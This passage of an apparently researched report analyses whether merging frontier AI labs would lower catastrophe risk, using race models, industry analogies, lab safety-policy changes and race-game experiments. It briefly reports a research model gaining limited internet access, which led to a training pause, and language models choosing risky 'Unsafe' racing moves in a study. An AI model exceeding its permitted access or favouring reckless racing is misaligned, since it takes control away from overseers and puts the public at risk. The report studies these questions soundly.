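Which labs merge also matters in this model. All the developers end up with the same restrictions, and the one that most wants to win determines how tight they are. If the two most cautious of three labs merged, the third would still determine the restrictions, and the risk would rise slightly because only two labs were left.

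### Where the models agree and differ

Going from two labs to one makes the biggest difference in all these models. The table compares this with going from three labs to two, using the worked examples and Gan's main case.

| Model | Change in catastrophe risk from three labs to two | Change from two labs to one |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | −8 points | −67 points |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, simplified | −3 | −8 |
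| Gan | −22 | −47 |
| Fudenberg and Koh, at the ceiling | −8 | −56 |
| Polborn | +2 | −42 |

The models agree largely because they all assume that two labs that are level can take the prize from each other, a threat that disappears when only one lab remains. The models' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent studies would be. If labs race mainly for other reasons, such as impatience or a founder's ambition, removing the last rival would have less effect.

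The models differ more in how they combine the labs' risks. In the oldest model and the fixed-pool model, only the winner's safety counts. Fudenberg and Koh, like Polborn, count only the most advanced or most reckless lab. Gan's main case averages over the labs. In these versions, an extra lab moving at the same speed adds no danger. That is reasonable if the main risk is an unknown threshold that every lab would reach with the same methods. But if each lab could separately lose control of a model or make a fatal mistake, the dangers should add up.

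Gan tests this by giving every lab a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the three-lab total. The condition becomes

*V* = 3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)π

The hurdle is 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Each lab therefore goes fastest in a three-lab race. A fourth lab would slow the others down a little, but the total risk would still rise because there would be more labs. Interpolating between Gan's published figures gives a chance of catastrophe of about 4 percent with one lab, 55 percent with two, 75 percent with three, 83 percent with four and 87 percent with five. In this version, going from three labs to one would cut the risk from 75 percent to 37 percent even if the remaining lab didn't slow down.

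Fudenberg and Koh suspect that adding up the danger from each lab could also make stopping harder. If a close follower added to the danger, dropping out would make the race safer for the other labs, which might then race for longer.

The models also differ on compute. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool, so a merger in their model combines what the separate firms had. Gan's labs each keep their own, so the one-lab row describes an industry with two fewer labs, not a merged developer with three times the compute. This wouldn't matter if the merged developer could freely choose how much compute to put into capability research. Gan's results depend on that amount, so a developer with three times the compute would use a third of the share and still take 69 months. But if it wanted speed for some reason other than competition and kept half of its compute in capability research,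 it would finish in about 12.5 months, as calculated earlier, and the catastrophe risk would be above the 81 percent for four separate labs.

Fudenberg and Koh leave compute out of their model, and all the firms in it advance at the same speed. A merger can therefore change where the race stops but not how quickly firms get there.

None of these models describes customers well. In Gan's model, a lab gets no value from the compute it uses to serve customers, so the single developer doesn't mind selling the same AI models for years. Real customers would pay more for better ones, which would probably make the developer speed up its research. But slowing research would also free compute to sell to customers, which would give the developer a reason to go slower. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits throughout, and the merged firm still accepts a 22 percent chance of disaster to increase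 its profits. In both models, owners ignore what customers gain from better AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

### Adding a foreign rival

In these models, all labs are alike and none is under a different government. If a Chinese lab were as capable as a merged American developer, the merger would leave two competitors, so the second row of each table would apply. In Gan's main case, the risk would then be 53 percent instead of 6 percent. In Polborn's model, the risk would be slightly higher than before the merger.

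But Chinese labs are currently a few months behind, so a merged developer might be able to slow down a little without losing its lead. In Gan's model, cutting research from 50 to 25 percent of compute delays the end of the period by about four months, roughly the current gap, and reduces the risk from 75 to 66 percent. A delay of up to 12 months could reduce it to 47 percent. These figures exclude any danger from the Chinese lab's own work and assume that the lab wouldn't speed up in response.

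The oldest model supports pooling compute more directly, because in it a leader can take more precautions when it is further ahead. If a merger doubled the American lead, the winner could take twice as many precautions. But if the American and Chinese developers minded losing to each other twice as much as the American labs do now, the larger lead would not add any safety.

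## Would a merged developer put more into safety research?

A merged developer that slowed its capability research could use the spare compute to serve customers instead of for safety research. The race models are of little help in predicting which it would choose, because in some of them safety just means going slower, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* fixes every lab's safety share at 5 percent of compute. The choice depends on who benefits from safety findings, who pays for accidents and what the developer's owner wants.

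### Research that helps a rival

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, compare three arrangements between two firms. The firms can be rivals in everything, cooperate on research while competing for customers, or act as one monopolist. Research lowers a firm's production costs, and a fraction β of the benefit (the spillover) reaches the other firm free. An AI lab's costs include accidents and repairs, so the model can also describe safety research.

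In the model, firms first choose how much research to do, then how much to produce. If one firm does *x* units of research, its own unit cost falls by *x* and its rival's falls by β*x*, where β measures spillovers. The firm's lower cost takes sales from the rival, but the rival's own lower cost helps it win sales. On balance, research hurts the rival when β is below one half and helps it when β is above one half. Separate firms ignore this effect. Firms that set their research jointly take it into account, so they do less research than separate firms when β is below one half and more when it is above.

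A full merger increases research once β is above about 0.41, as a correction published in 1990 makes clear. The threshold is lower because a monopolist also keeps more of the value of each improvement. Research by each firm is

rivals: *x* = *g*(2 − β) / (4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

full merger: *x* = *g*(1 + β) / (4*b*γ − (1 + β)²)

Here *g* is the highest price any customer would pay minus the unit cost before research, *b* is how fast the price falls as sales rise, and γ sets the cost of research. The table uses *g* = 10, *b* = 1 and γ = 2.

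| | Research per lab, β = 0.2 | Total sales, β = 0.2 | Research per lab, β = 0.8 | Total sales, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 2.63 | 8.77 | 1.75 | 8.77 |
| Cooperation on research only | 1.59 | 7.94 | 3.13 | 10.42 |
| Full merger | 1.83 | 6.10 | 3.78 | 8.40 |

With small spillovers, merging cuts research by about 30 percent. With large spillovers, it more than doubles research, but customers still buy slightly less than they would from two rivals.

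### Do safety findings spread more easily?

Suppose β is 0.8 for safety research and 0.2 for capability research, and the two kinds of research are otherwise alike. Safety would then make up 40 percent of the rivals' research and 67 percent of the merged developer's. Real labs give safety a much smaller share, so only the direction of the change is informative.

Labs publish many of their safety findings, which supports a high value of β. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that frontier labs do too little safety research, partly because of these spillovers and because the upfront costs are large. But capability findings also spread, through distillation and through quick imitation, as happened with OpenAI's o1. If β were 0.6 for capability research, a merger would increase both kinds of research, and safety's share would rise only from 46 to 56 percent.

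Spillovers may depend more on how general research is than on whether it is about safety. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect generic research to spread more easily than applied development. Other labs can reuse a general method for training models to refuse dangerous requests, but they learn much less from one lab's search for flaws in its own model. The spillover argument for merging is therefore stronger for general safety methods than for routine testing.

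A merger would also change the spillovers. In the 1990 correction, integrated laboratories can raise β to 1, so that each team fully uses the other's discoveries. In the example, each team would then do 5 units of research, more than either rival does at any level of spillover. If this applied to both safety and capability research, safety's share would rise only from 40 to 50 percent, and capability research would nearly double. The calculation assumes that the two teams never make the same discovery, so it probably overstates the increase.

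### Who pays for an accident?

As in the earlier example of a risky training run, a merged developer would take into account losses that would otherwise fall on rival labs. These include damage to the industry's reputation, a danger Trout compares to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in the US.

The merged developer would also have more profit to protect. Suppose three labs each expect $100 billion in future profits, and merging raises the total to $450 billion because they no longer undercut each other's prices. If a safety measure lowers the chance of a disaster that would close the whole industry by one percentage point, it is worth $1 billion to each separate lab and $4.5 billion to the merged developer. Of that $4.5 billion, $3 billion comes from combining the profits the labs already expected, and $1.5 billion comes from higher prices.

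A merged developer would also have more to lose from legal liability, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. Lawyers call this problem judgment-proofness. If an accident did $1 trillion of damage to the public, a lab worth $300 billion could lose at most 30 percent of that, while a merged developer worth $900 billion could lose up to 90 percent. But Trout also warns that firms take less care when they expect a government bailout. A government that depended on a single AI developer might find it very hard to let that developer fail.

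Larger profits could also make AI more dangerous. Vipra and Korinek point out that firms with monopoly profits could save up for larger training runs sooner and use their buying power to pay less for chips and researchers. More capable models can fail or cause harm in more ways. If a merged developer doubled its safety research while tripling its capability research, its safety researchers might know more than before and still be less prepared for the next model.

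### Safety as a selling point

Competing labs have a commercial reason to be safe if customers prefer safer models. *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026) suggests that a company choosing between two similarly capable models would consider their safety, especially if an accident could be expensive. Frazier's possible example is that business leaders may adopt xAI's Grok more slowly than some versions of ChatGPT. A merged developer would have less reason to worry about losing such customers, who would have fewer alternatives.

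This kind of competition works only if customers can tell which model is safer and have a real choice of models. Frazier thinks outside research and disclosure laws are helping customers judge safety, but that the market still offers too little choice.

Customers also care most about accidents that would hurt them. A bank might pay extra for a model that doesn't reveal its clients' data, but it has much less reason to pay for a lower chance that someone else will use the model to build a weapon. Trout similarly concludes that markets discipline firms least over catastrophes that harm people other than their customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that safety may be somewhat profitable, but argues that fierce competition can distort a lab's view of its costs and benefits. Removing competition would therefore weaken an incentive to prevent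 everyday failures. A merged developer would also bear more of the losses from accidents, which would strengthen its incentive most for disasters that affect the whole industry.

Even for everyday failures, the number of AI providers may have little effect on investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to handle bookings. The agencies lose money when the chatbot gives bad advice, so they will pay a higher fee for a safer one. The provider has to bargain over that fee and receives only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little in safety.

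Tsoy argues that competition between providers would lower their fees without changing anyone's investment in safety, because extra safety is worth the same to a customer whatever else it could buy. By that reasoning, a merger would leave safety investment unchanged. But in Tsoy's formulas, a provider also invests more when it serves more customers, since they all benefit from the same safety training, and a merged provider would serve more of them. If those customers also do some safety training themselves, they respond by cutting it just enough to keep the overall level of safety the same. The model covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks.

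Rivals also have the skill and motive to expose each other's failures, as Forethought noted. After a merger, many of the people best able to recognise a dangerous shortcut would work for the company taking it. Regulators would have fewer developers to watch, but Vipra and Korinek warn that a dominant developer would have more reason and more money to lobby them.

### Which customers does a monopolist try to please?

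A monopolist can set the quality of its product as well as the price, and it may provide too much quality or too little. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, explained that a monopolist charging a single price bases quality on how much more the customer closest to leaving would pay for an improvement, without considering how much customers who are certain to buy value it. The improvement's value to society depends on how much the average customer values it, which can't be inferred from the price.

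For example, suppose ten companies each pay a developer $100 million a year, and a new safety feature would cost the developer $50 million a year. Nine of the companies value the feature at $10 million each. The tenth is close to cancelling and values it at $2 million. If the developer needs to keep the tenth company, it can raise the price by only $2 million per company, which brings in $20 million. It won't add the feature, even though the ten companies together value it at $92 million.

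Now suppose the nine companies value the feature at $2 million each and the tenth values it at $10 million. If the nine would stay after a $10 million price increase, the developer can collect an extra $100 million from the ten companies. It adds the feature, although they value it at only $28 million in total.

Either case could apply to AI. If the customers closest to leaving are hobbyists who could use a free model, the developer would provide too little safety. If they are hospitals and banks that are still nervous about using AI, it would have a strong reason to reassure them. Competing labs also have this problem, since they design their products for customers who might switch. Spence compares a monopolist with the ideal outcome, so the result doesn't show that competition would do better.

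A developer could also sell several versions at different prices. Lambertini (1998), in *Does Monopoly Undersupply Product Quality?*, studies a monopolist's tendency to provide too little quality in every version except the best. Making the cheaper versions worse gives customers who would pay for the best one less reason to switch. A merged developer might therefore sell a very safe model to large companies and a less safe one to everyone else. That would be a poor result if criminals could cause as much harm with the cheaper model.

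In all these cases, the developer considers only what its customers will pay for, and many of the people AI could harm aren't customers. Vipra and Korinek note that monopoly may have one advantage here, because higher prices reduce the use of a harmful product. They also suggest regulating the leading developers like public utilities, with minimum safety standards. Spence thought that a traditional form of utility regulation, which limits profit to a percentage of the capital invested, might have advantages when a firm can vary the quality of its product. For AI, such a limit could have a serious drawback, because a developer could raise its permitted profit as easily by buying chips for capability research as by buying them for safety research.

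### One safety method or several?

Separate labs can try different ways of making models safe. Suppose each of three labs uses its own method, and each method has an independent 20 percent chance of containing a serious, unnoticed flaw. There is a 49 percent chance that at least one lab's method is flawed, but only a 0.8 percent chance that all three are. A merged developer that used one method everywhere would have a 20 percent chance of a flaw in all its models.

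If a single flawed model could cause a global catastrophe, the merger would be safer because it would reduce the chance of a flawed model from 49 to 20 percent. Separate labs would be safer if a flaw caused only limited damage and customers could switch to another lab's model. Vipra and Korinek worry about the second kind of problem because when many industries depend on the same model, they all inherit its errors, and an attacker who corrupts its training data can affect them all at once.

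A merged developer could do better than either arrangement by applying all three methods to every model. If any one method were enough to prevent a disaster, the chance of failure would fall to 0.8 percent. But the developer might stop paying for the duplication, as it might with rival research teams, and its staff might come to share assumptions. If all three methods missed the same kinds of flaw, the real chance of failure could be close to 20 percent.

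### Safety research that improves capability

Some safety research also makes models more useful. For example, training a model to follow instructions can make it more helpful to customers and less likely to do something harmful. Competing labs have a strong reason to do this work even if they care little about safety.

A merger could weaken the incentive to fund safety research by removing the gain from taking a rival's customers. Suppose a safety method costs $50 million to develop and would save each of two labs $20 million in accident costs. It would also bring the lab that developed it $40 million in profit, of which $35 million would come from the other lab's customers. A separate lab would gain $60 million, so it would develop the method. A merged developer would save $40 million in accident costs but earn only $5 million in new profit. Its total gain of $45 million would be less than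 the cost of the method, so it would not develop it.

Research that improves both safety and capability can speed up a race between labs. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that pool some of their research and do the rest separately. In the model, information they share for the joint work also helps their separate work, so the two kinds of research reinforce each other. If rival labs pooled only their safety research, some of the results could still help them build more capable models.

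Even research that only reduces danger can have this effect, because labs may respond by going faster. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, the three racing labs do more capability research, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. Labs bound by a shared limit on research speed also speed up, but from a much slower pace.

### What does the owner want?

The owner's aims could matter more than the merger itself. Suppose a safety project would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by Δ*p*. The catastrophe would cost the owner *V* and everyone else *L*. The project costs *C*, and it delays the next model, which costs the owner a further *D*. If θ is the weight that the owner gives to other people's losses compared with its own, it will fund the project when

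Δ*p*(*V* + θ*L*) > *C* + *D*

Suppose the project costs $30 billion and lowers the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point. The merged developer is worth $900 billion, and a catastrophe would cost everyone else $20 trillion. The table shows three possible owners. The military owner counts half of the public's losses, because it ignores foreigners' losses, and it would pay $150 billion to avoid the delay.

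| Owner's main aim | Weight on others' losses, θ | Expected benefit to the owner | Cost including delay | Does it fund the project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0 | $9 billion | $30 billion | No |
| Military advantage | 0.5 | $109 billion | $180 billion | No |
| Public mission | 1 | $209 billion | $30 billion | Yes |

A profit-seeking merged developer would fund the project if liability law or its own charter made it weigh other people's losses at least 10.5 percent as heavily as its own. A separate lab worth $300 billion would need to weigh them about 13 percent as heavily. Merging barely changes the decision in this example because nearly all of the harm falls on people outside the industry. A merger would matter more for accidents that mainly hurt the labs.

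The military owner's decision depends on how far ahead it thinks it is. If its rivals fell further behind and the cost of delay dropped below about $79 billion, it would fund the same project. It would also have its own reasons to pay for some safety work, such as making models obey orders and protecting them from theft. But it might keep the results secret, so other developers would benefit less than they do from published research.

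The effect of a commercial merger on safety research would depend partly on which lab's policies the merged developer kept. Suppose three labs each have 100 units of research compute and give 2, 6 and 10 of them to safety, or 18 in total. Safety research would get 30 units if the merged developer adopted the most cautious lab's policy, but 6 if it adopted the least cautious lab's. Vipra and Korinek accept that a monopoly run by a responsible developer would be better than a reckless race, but they doubt that good intentions would always withstand investor pressure. In 2023 OpenAI limited its investors' profits, but the limit for Microsoft was reportedly 100 times its investment, too high to remove the profit motive. OpenAI dropped the limits when it restructured in 2025.

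A public owner can behave differently from a private one, even when both have a monopoly. Frazier uses Western Union, which dominated American telegraphy, as a warning about monopoly. In 1883, sending ten words cost 38 cents in the United States, while sending twenty words cost 25 cents in England. Frazier credits competition in Europe for the lower price, but the British Post Office had held a legal monopoly on inland telegrams since taking over the private companies in 1870. British messages travelled shorter distances, which probably explains some of the difference. The Post Office also had a duty to serve the public, while Western Union had to pay shareholders.

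## What has competition done to safety in practice?

Competition can make a firm careful if accidents cost it money, or careless if customers reward speed. Both have happened in other industries, and the outcome often depends on who notices a failure and who bears the losses.

### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned all American nuclear power reactors, and most utilities had only one or two. The utilities' prices covered their costs whether or not the reactors ran well. Many states then opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

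In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2011) used 40 years of monthly data to compare the sold reactors with the others. Output at the sold reactors rose by about 10 percent, mainly because they spent less time shut down. In a draft of the paper, Davis and Wolfram also estimated that automatic emergency shutdowns fell by 30 percent. That fall was not quite statistically significant, but they could rule out an increase of more than about 5 percent.

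Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, made a similar comparison with more measures of safety. Relative to the other plants, the sold ones had fewer fires, fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Hausman attributes this to the money owners lose when safety problems shut plants down. At the profit of about $120,000 an hour that Davis and Wolfram give for a typical plant, a ten-day shutdown would cost about $29 million, plus repairs.

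The improvement may be smaller than these studies suggest. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected several problems with the data and methods in this research and found a much weaker effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant without the data for 2008 and 2009. The evidence that safety didn't get worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved.

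The sales also consolidated the industry, and by 2011 three companies owned more than a third of US nuclear capacity. In the draft, each additional reactor a company operated raised the output of its other reactors by about half a percentage point of capacity, but the estimate was imprecise and most of the overall gain came from the sales themselves. Davis and Wolfram didn't separately estimate whether reactors in larger fleets had fewer emergency shutdowns, so their work doesn't show whether consolidation made reactors safer.

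Reactor owners also had little to gain from finishing a job before a rival did, because a plant could sell all the power it produced. An AI lab loses revenue if a safety problem forces it to withdraw a model, as a reactor owner does during a shutdown, but it can also win customers by releasing a model a month early. Hausman warns that the risk of a catastrophe can't be measured directly, and that the result depended on a strict regulator that could close unsafe plants. The United States has no comparable regulator for AI.

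### Racing to publish protein structures

Scientific races are more like capability research. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often without knowing how far rival teams have got, and whoever publishes first gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied whether this competition lowers the quality of the biologists' work. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public database that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data.

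Hill and Stein used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how many citations its structure would get, and treated this prediction as a measure of the structure's potential importance. Structures at the 90th percentile of this measure were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th percentile. Scientists also finished the higher-ranked structures more than two months faster, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

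Important proteins might be harder to study, so Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of structures. These groups cared less about being first, and they published only about 20 percent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 percent for other scientists. Quality fell less with importance in their work than in other scientists' work, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Hill and Stein also surveyed researchers in several fields and randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who expected more competition worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

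This is good evidence that racing makes people less careful, but weaker evidence for merging. The publicly funded groups had a different mission as well as less reason to race. Putting two rival university teams under one director would end their race but wouldn't give them that mission.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work, at a typical cost of $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the database was founded in 1971. An AI lab can also fix many faults after it releases a model, but it can't undo a catastrophe or recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

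### Garages that pass too many cars

In some markets, customers want a company to be less careful. New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. A driver whose car passes avoids an expensive repair and may return to the garage for other work. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages to see whether competition made the garages too lenient.

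Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The effect was strongest for cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. New garages were more likely than established ones to respond to competition by being lenient, while garages with loyal customers responded less. Each additional competitor added less to the effect, which stopped growing after about the sixth.

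An AI lab might similarly lose customers to a rival whose model refuses fewer requests, even if some of those refusals protect other people. Merging the labs would reduce that pressure, and if the New York pattern applied, going from three labs to one would matter more than going from eight to six. But garages had fewer honest ways to attract customers because the New York market restricted prices, whereas AI labs can cut their prices or make better models.

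The garages may be even more like the outside evaluators that test AI models. If labs could choose among evaluators that depended on their fees, the most lenient evaluators might get the most work. Merging the labs wouldn't solve this problem, because the evaluators would then have only one large American customer.

Competition can also punish misconduct. A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* found that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterward, but the effect was significant only for those facing competitive pressure. In New York, by contrast, many customers benefited from the misconduct.

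### Banks

Economists have studied competition and risk more thoroughly in banking than in most industries. A bank with secure profits loses more if it fails, so it has a reason to lend carefully. In support of this idea, Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) found that US banks with more market power held more capital to absorb losses. But a very large bank may take more risks if it expects the government to rescue it. A bank with little competition can also charge borrowers more, which may push them into riskier projects.

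Studies of bank competition and stability disagree so much that the average result, across 598 estimates in 31 studies, is close to zero, even after correcting for publication bias. They disagree partly because they measure competition and stability differently. The effect also varies between countries, and competition seems to encourage more risk-taking where banks are more alike and deposit insurance is more generous.

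Both of those conditions partly apply to AI. The leading labs use similar methods, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside them, much as a failed bank's losses partly fall on the deposit insurer. Competition may therefore be more harmful in AI than the average for banking suggests. But a merged developer might expect a bailout, as very large banks do.

### Promises that depend on rivals

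AI labs' safety policies show that the labs expect competition to make safety harder. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models' capabilities. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

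Other labs wrote similar exceptions. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, disclose the adjustment and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

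These exceptions make sense if the most reckless lab determines the danger, as in Polborn's model, but less sense if each lab can cause a disaster on its own. They also aren't limited to American rivals, so a merged developer with such an exception could still relax its safeguards in response to a Chinese lab.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular reports on its models' risks. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that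 it didn't make sense to make commitments alone while competitors were moving ahead.

That is unusually direct evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic also said that dangerous capabilities were hard to measure and that governments had done less than it had hoped. A company may also prefer to blame its rivals for a decision it wanted to make anyway. But the new condition matches the race models, in which a lab with a larger lead can be more careful.

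### Less time and compute for safety

Testing times also seem to have shortened as competition increased. Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of other labs. Some testers of OpenAI's later model o3 had less than a week. People familiar with the testing blamed pressure to release models quickly. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

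OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Testers also had experience with earlier models by then, so shorter tests aren't necessarily worse. But in 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* in May 2024 that the team never received that much and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

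Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in 2024 that the company's staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16, mostly because people had left. OpenAI was growing quickly at the time, so their share of its workforce must have fallen even faster.

It is hard to tell how much of this happened because of competitors, since a monopolist would also have to divide scarce compute between customers and safety research. A better test would compare the share of compute each lab gives to safety as its lead grows and shrinks. Labs haven't published enough figures for that, and Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent of research compute covers only one week.

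### Good practices also spread

Rivals sometimes copy each other's precautions, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Anthropic published its safety policy for scaling AI models in September 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar policies.

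Governments deserve some of the credit, since Britain had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Labs also adopted each other's exceptions, and all three leading labs had some version of the competitor exception by April 2025, six months after Anthropic added its own.

More recently, Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its employees. About a month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its work from inside the company. OpenAI may have been planning this already, but the timing fits the idea that labs don't want to look less careful than their rivals. A merged developer would have no American rival at the frontier to copy or be compared with.

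### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It also reviews each model before letting its own staff use it and again before releasing it.

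The September pause shows that competition doesn't always prevent a leading lab from stopping. But OpenAI had a strong self-interest in stopping, because it had just lost some control of one of its models and another failure could have hurt the company. The pause also didn't visibly set OpenAI back much. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second.

Anthropic's decision is a stronger test because no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better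 filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

The pretraining delay probably won't slow AI progress much. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so its researchers can still improve the methods they will use when pretraining starts.

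In Gan's main case, each of three labs would accept another month of delay only if it lowered the cumulative hazard by about 8 percentage points. Anthropic's leaders may believe the danger is that high, care about more than their company's own losses, or expect the delay to set them back very little. The small estimated effect on progress makes the last explanation plausible. Anthropic also had the top-ranked model when Amodei made the announcement, so waiting would hurt it less than it would hurt a lab trying to catch up.

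We can't tell from either decision to pause whether a lab would accept a delay long enough to lose its position. A merged developer could delay longer without losing its lead, at least until a foreign lab caught up. But both pauses show that some restraint is possible without a merger, and without an agreement among labs to slow down together, which could raise antitrust problems.

### Race games with people

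*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested directly whether people take more risks when they fall behind. Its 338 participants played online in pairs, as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player at least 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player did.

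Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the average was nine. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. A winner or tied player then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

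The table gives a player's expected points in a nine-round race.

| What the players do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| This player chooses Unsafe once, the other never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A single Unsafe move can therefore win the prize at little risk and cut the other player's earnings from 59 to about 9. If both players keep choosing Unsafe, they lose heavily in the two riskier versions. In the 10 percent version they earn slightly more than if both had played safe, so that version isn't much of a dilemma.

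As planned, Fernández Domingos and Han tested whether people chose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent instead of 60 percent. They found no significant difference. People's scores on a separate test of willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices in the race either.

They then looked for other patterns and found that, among players who had just chosen Safe and were level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This resembles the exceptions in labs' safety policies, since one player's lack of caution made the other less cautious too.

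The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was only just statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates don't suggest that a lead made them more careful.

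Every player also had exactly one rival, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave without one. A better test of a merger would put one person in charge of both companies and compare that person's choices with those of competing players. The danger in the game threatened only the player who created it, unlike most of the danger in a real AI race.

### Race games with language models

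*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in the same game. Over the first five rounds, human players had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The seven AI models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Most of the models stuck to a narrower range of strategies than the human players, who varied widely.

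The researchers also varied the number of companies in each race, which the human experiment did not do. Two OpenAI models played 180 races with three, four or five companies.

| Model | Unsafe choices with 3 players | With 4 players | With 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Adding rivals didn't consistently make either model more reckless. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so the results can't isolate the effect of competition. If everyone chose Safe, each player gained a third of a point per round with three players but lost a fifth of a point per round with five. There was again no version with only one company.

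It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail for one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Newer models may do much better, but the researchers didn't run the same check on the seven models they compared with people.

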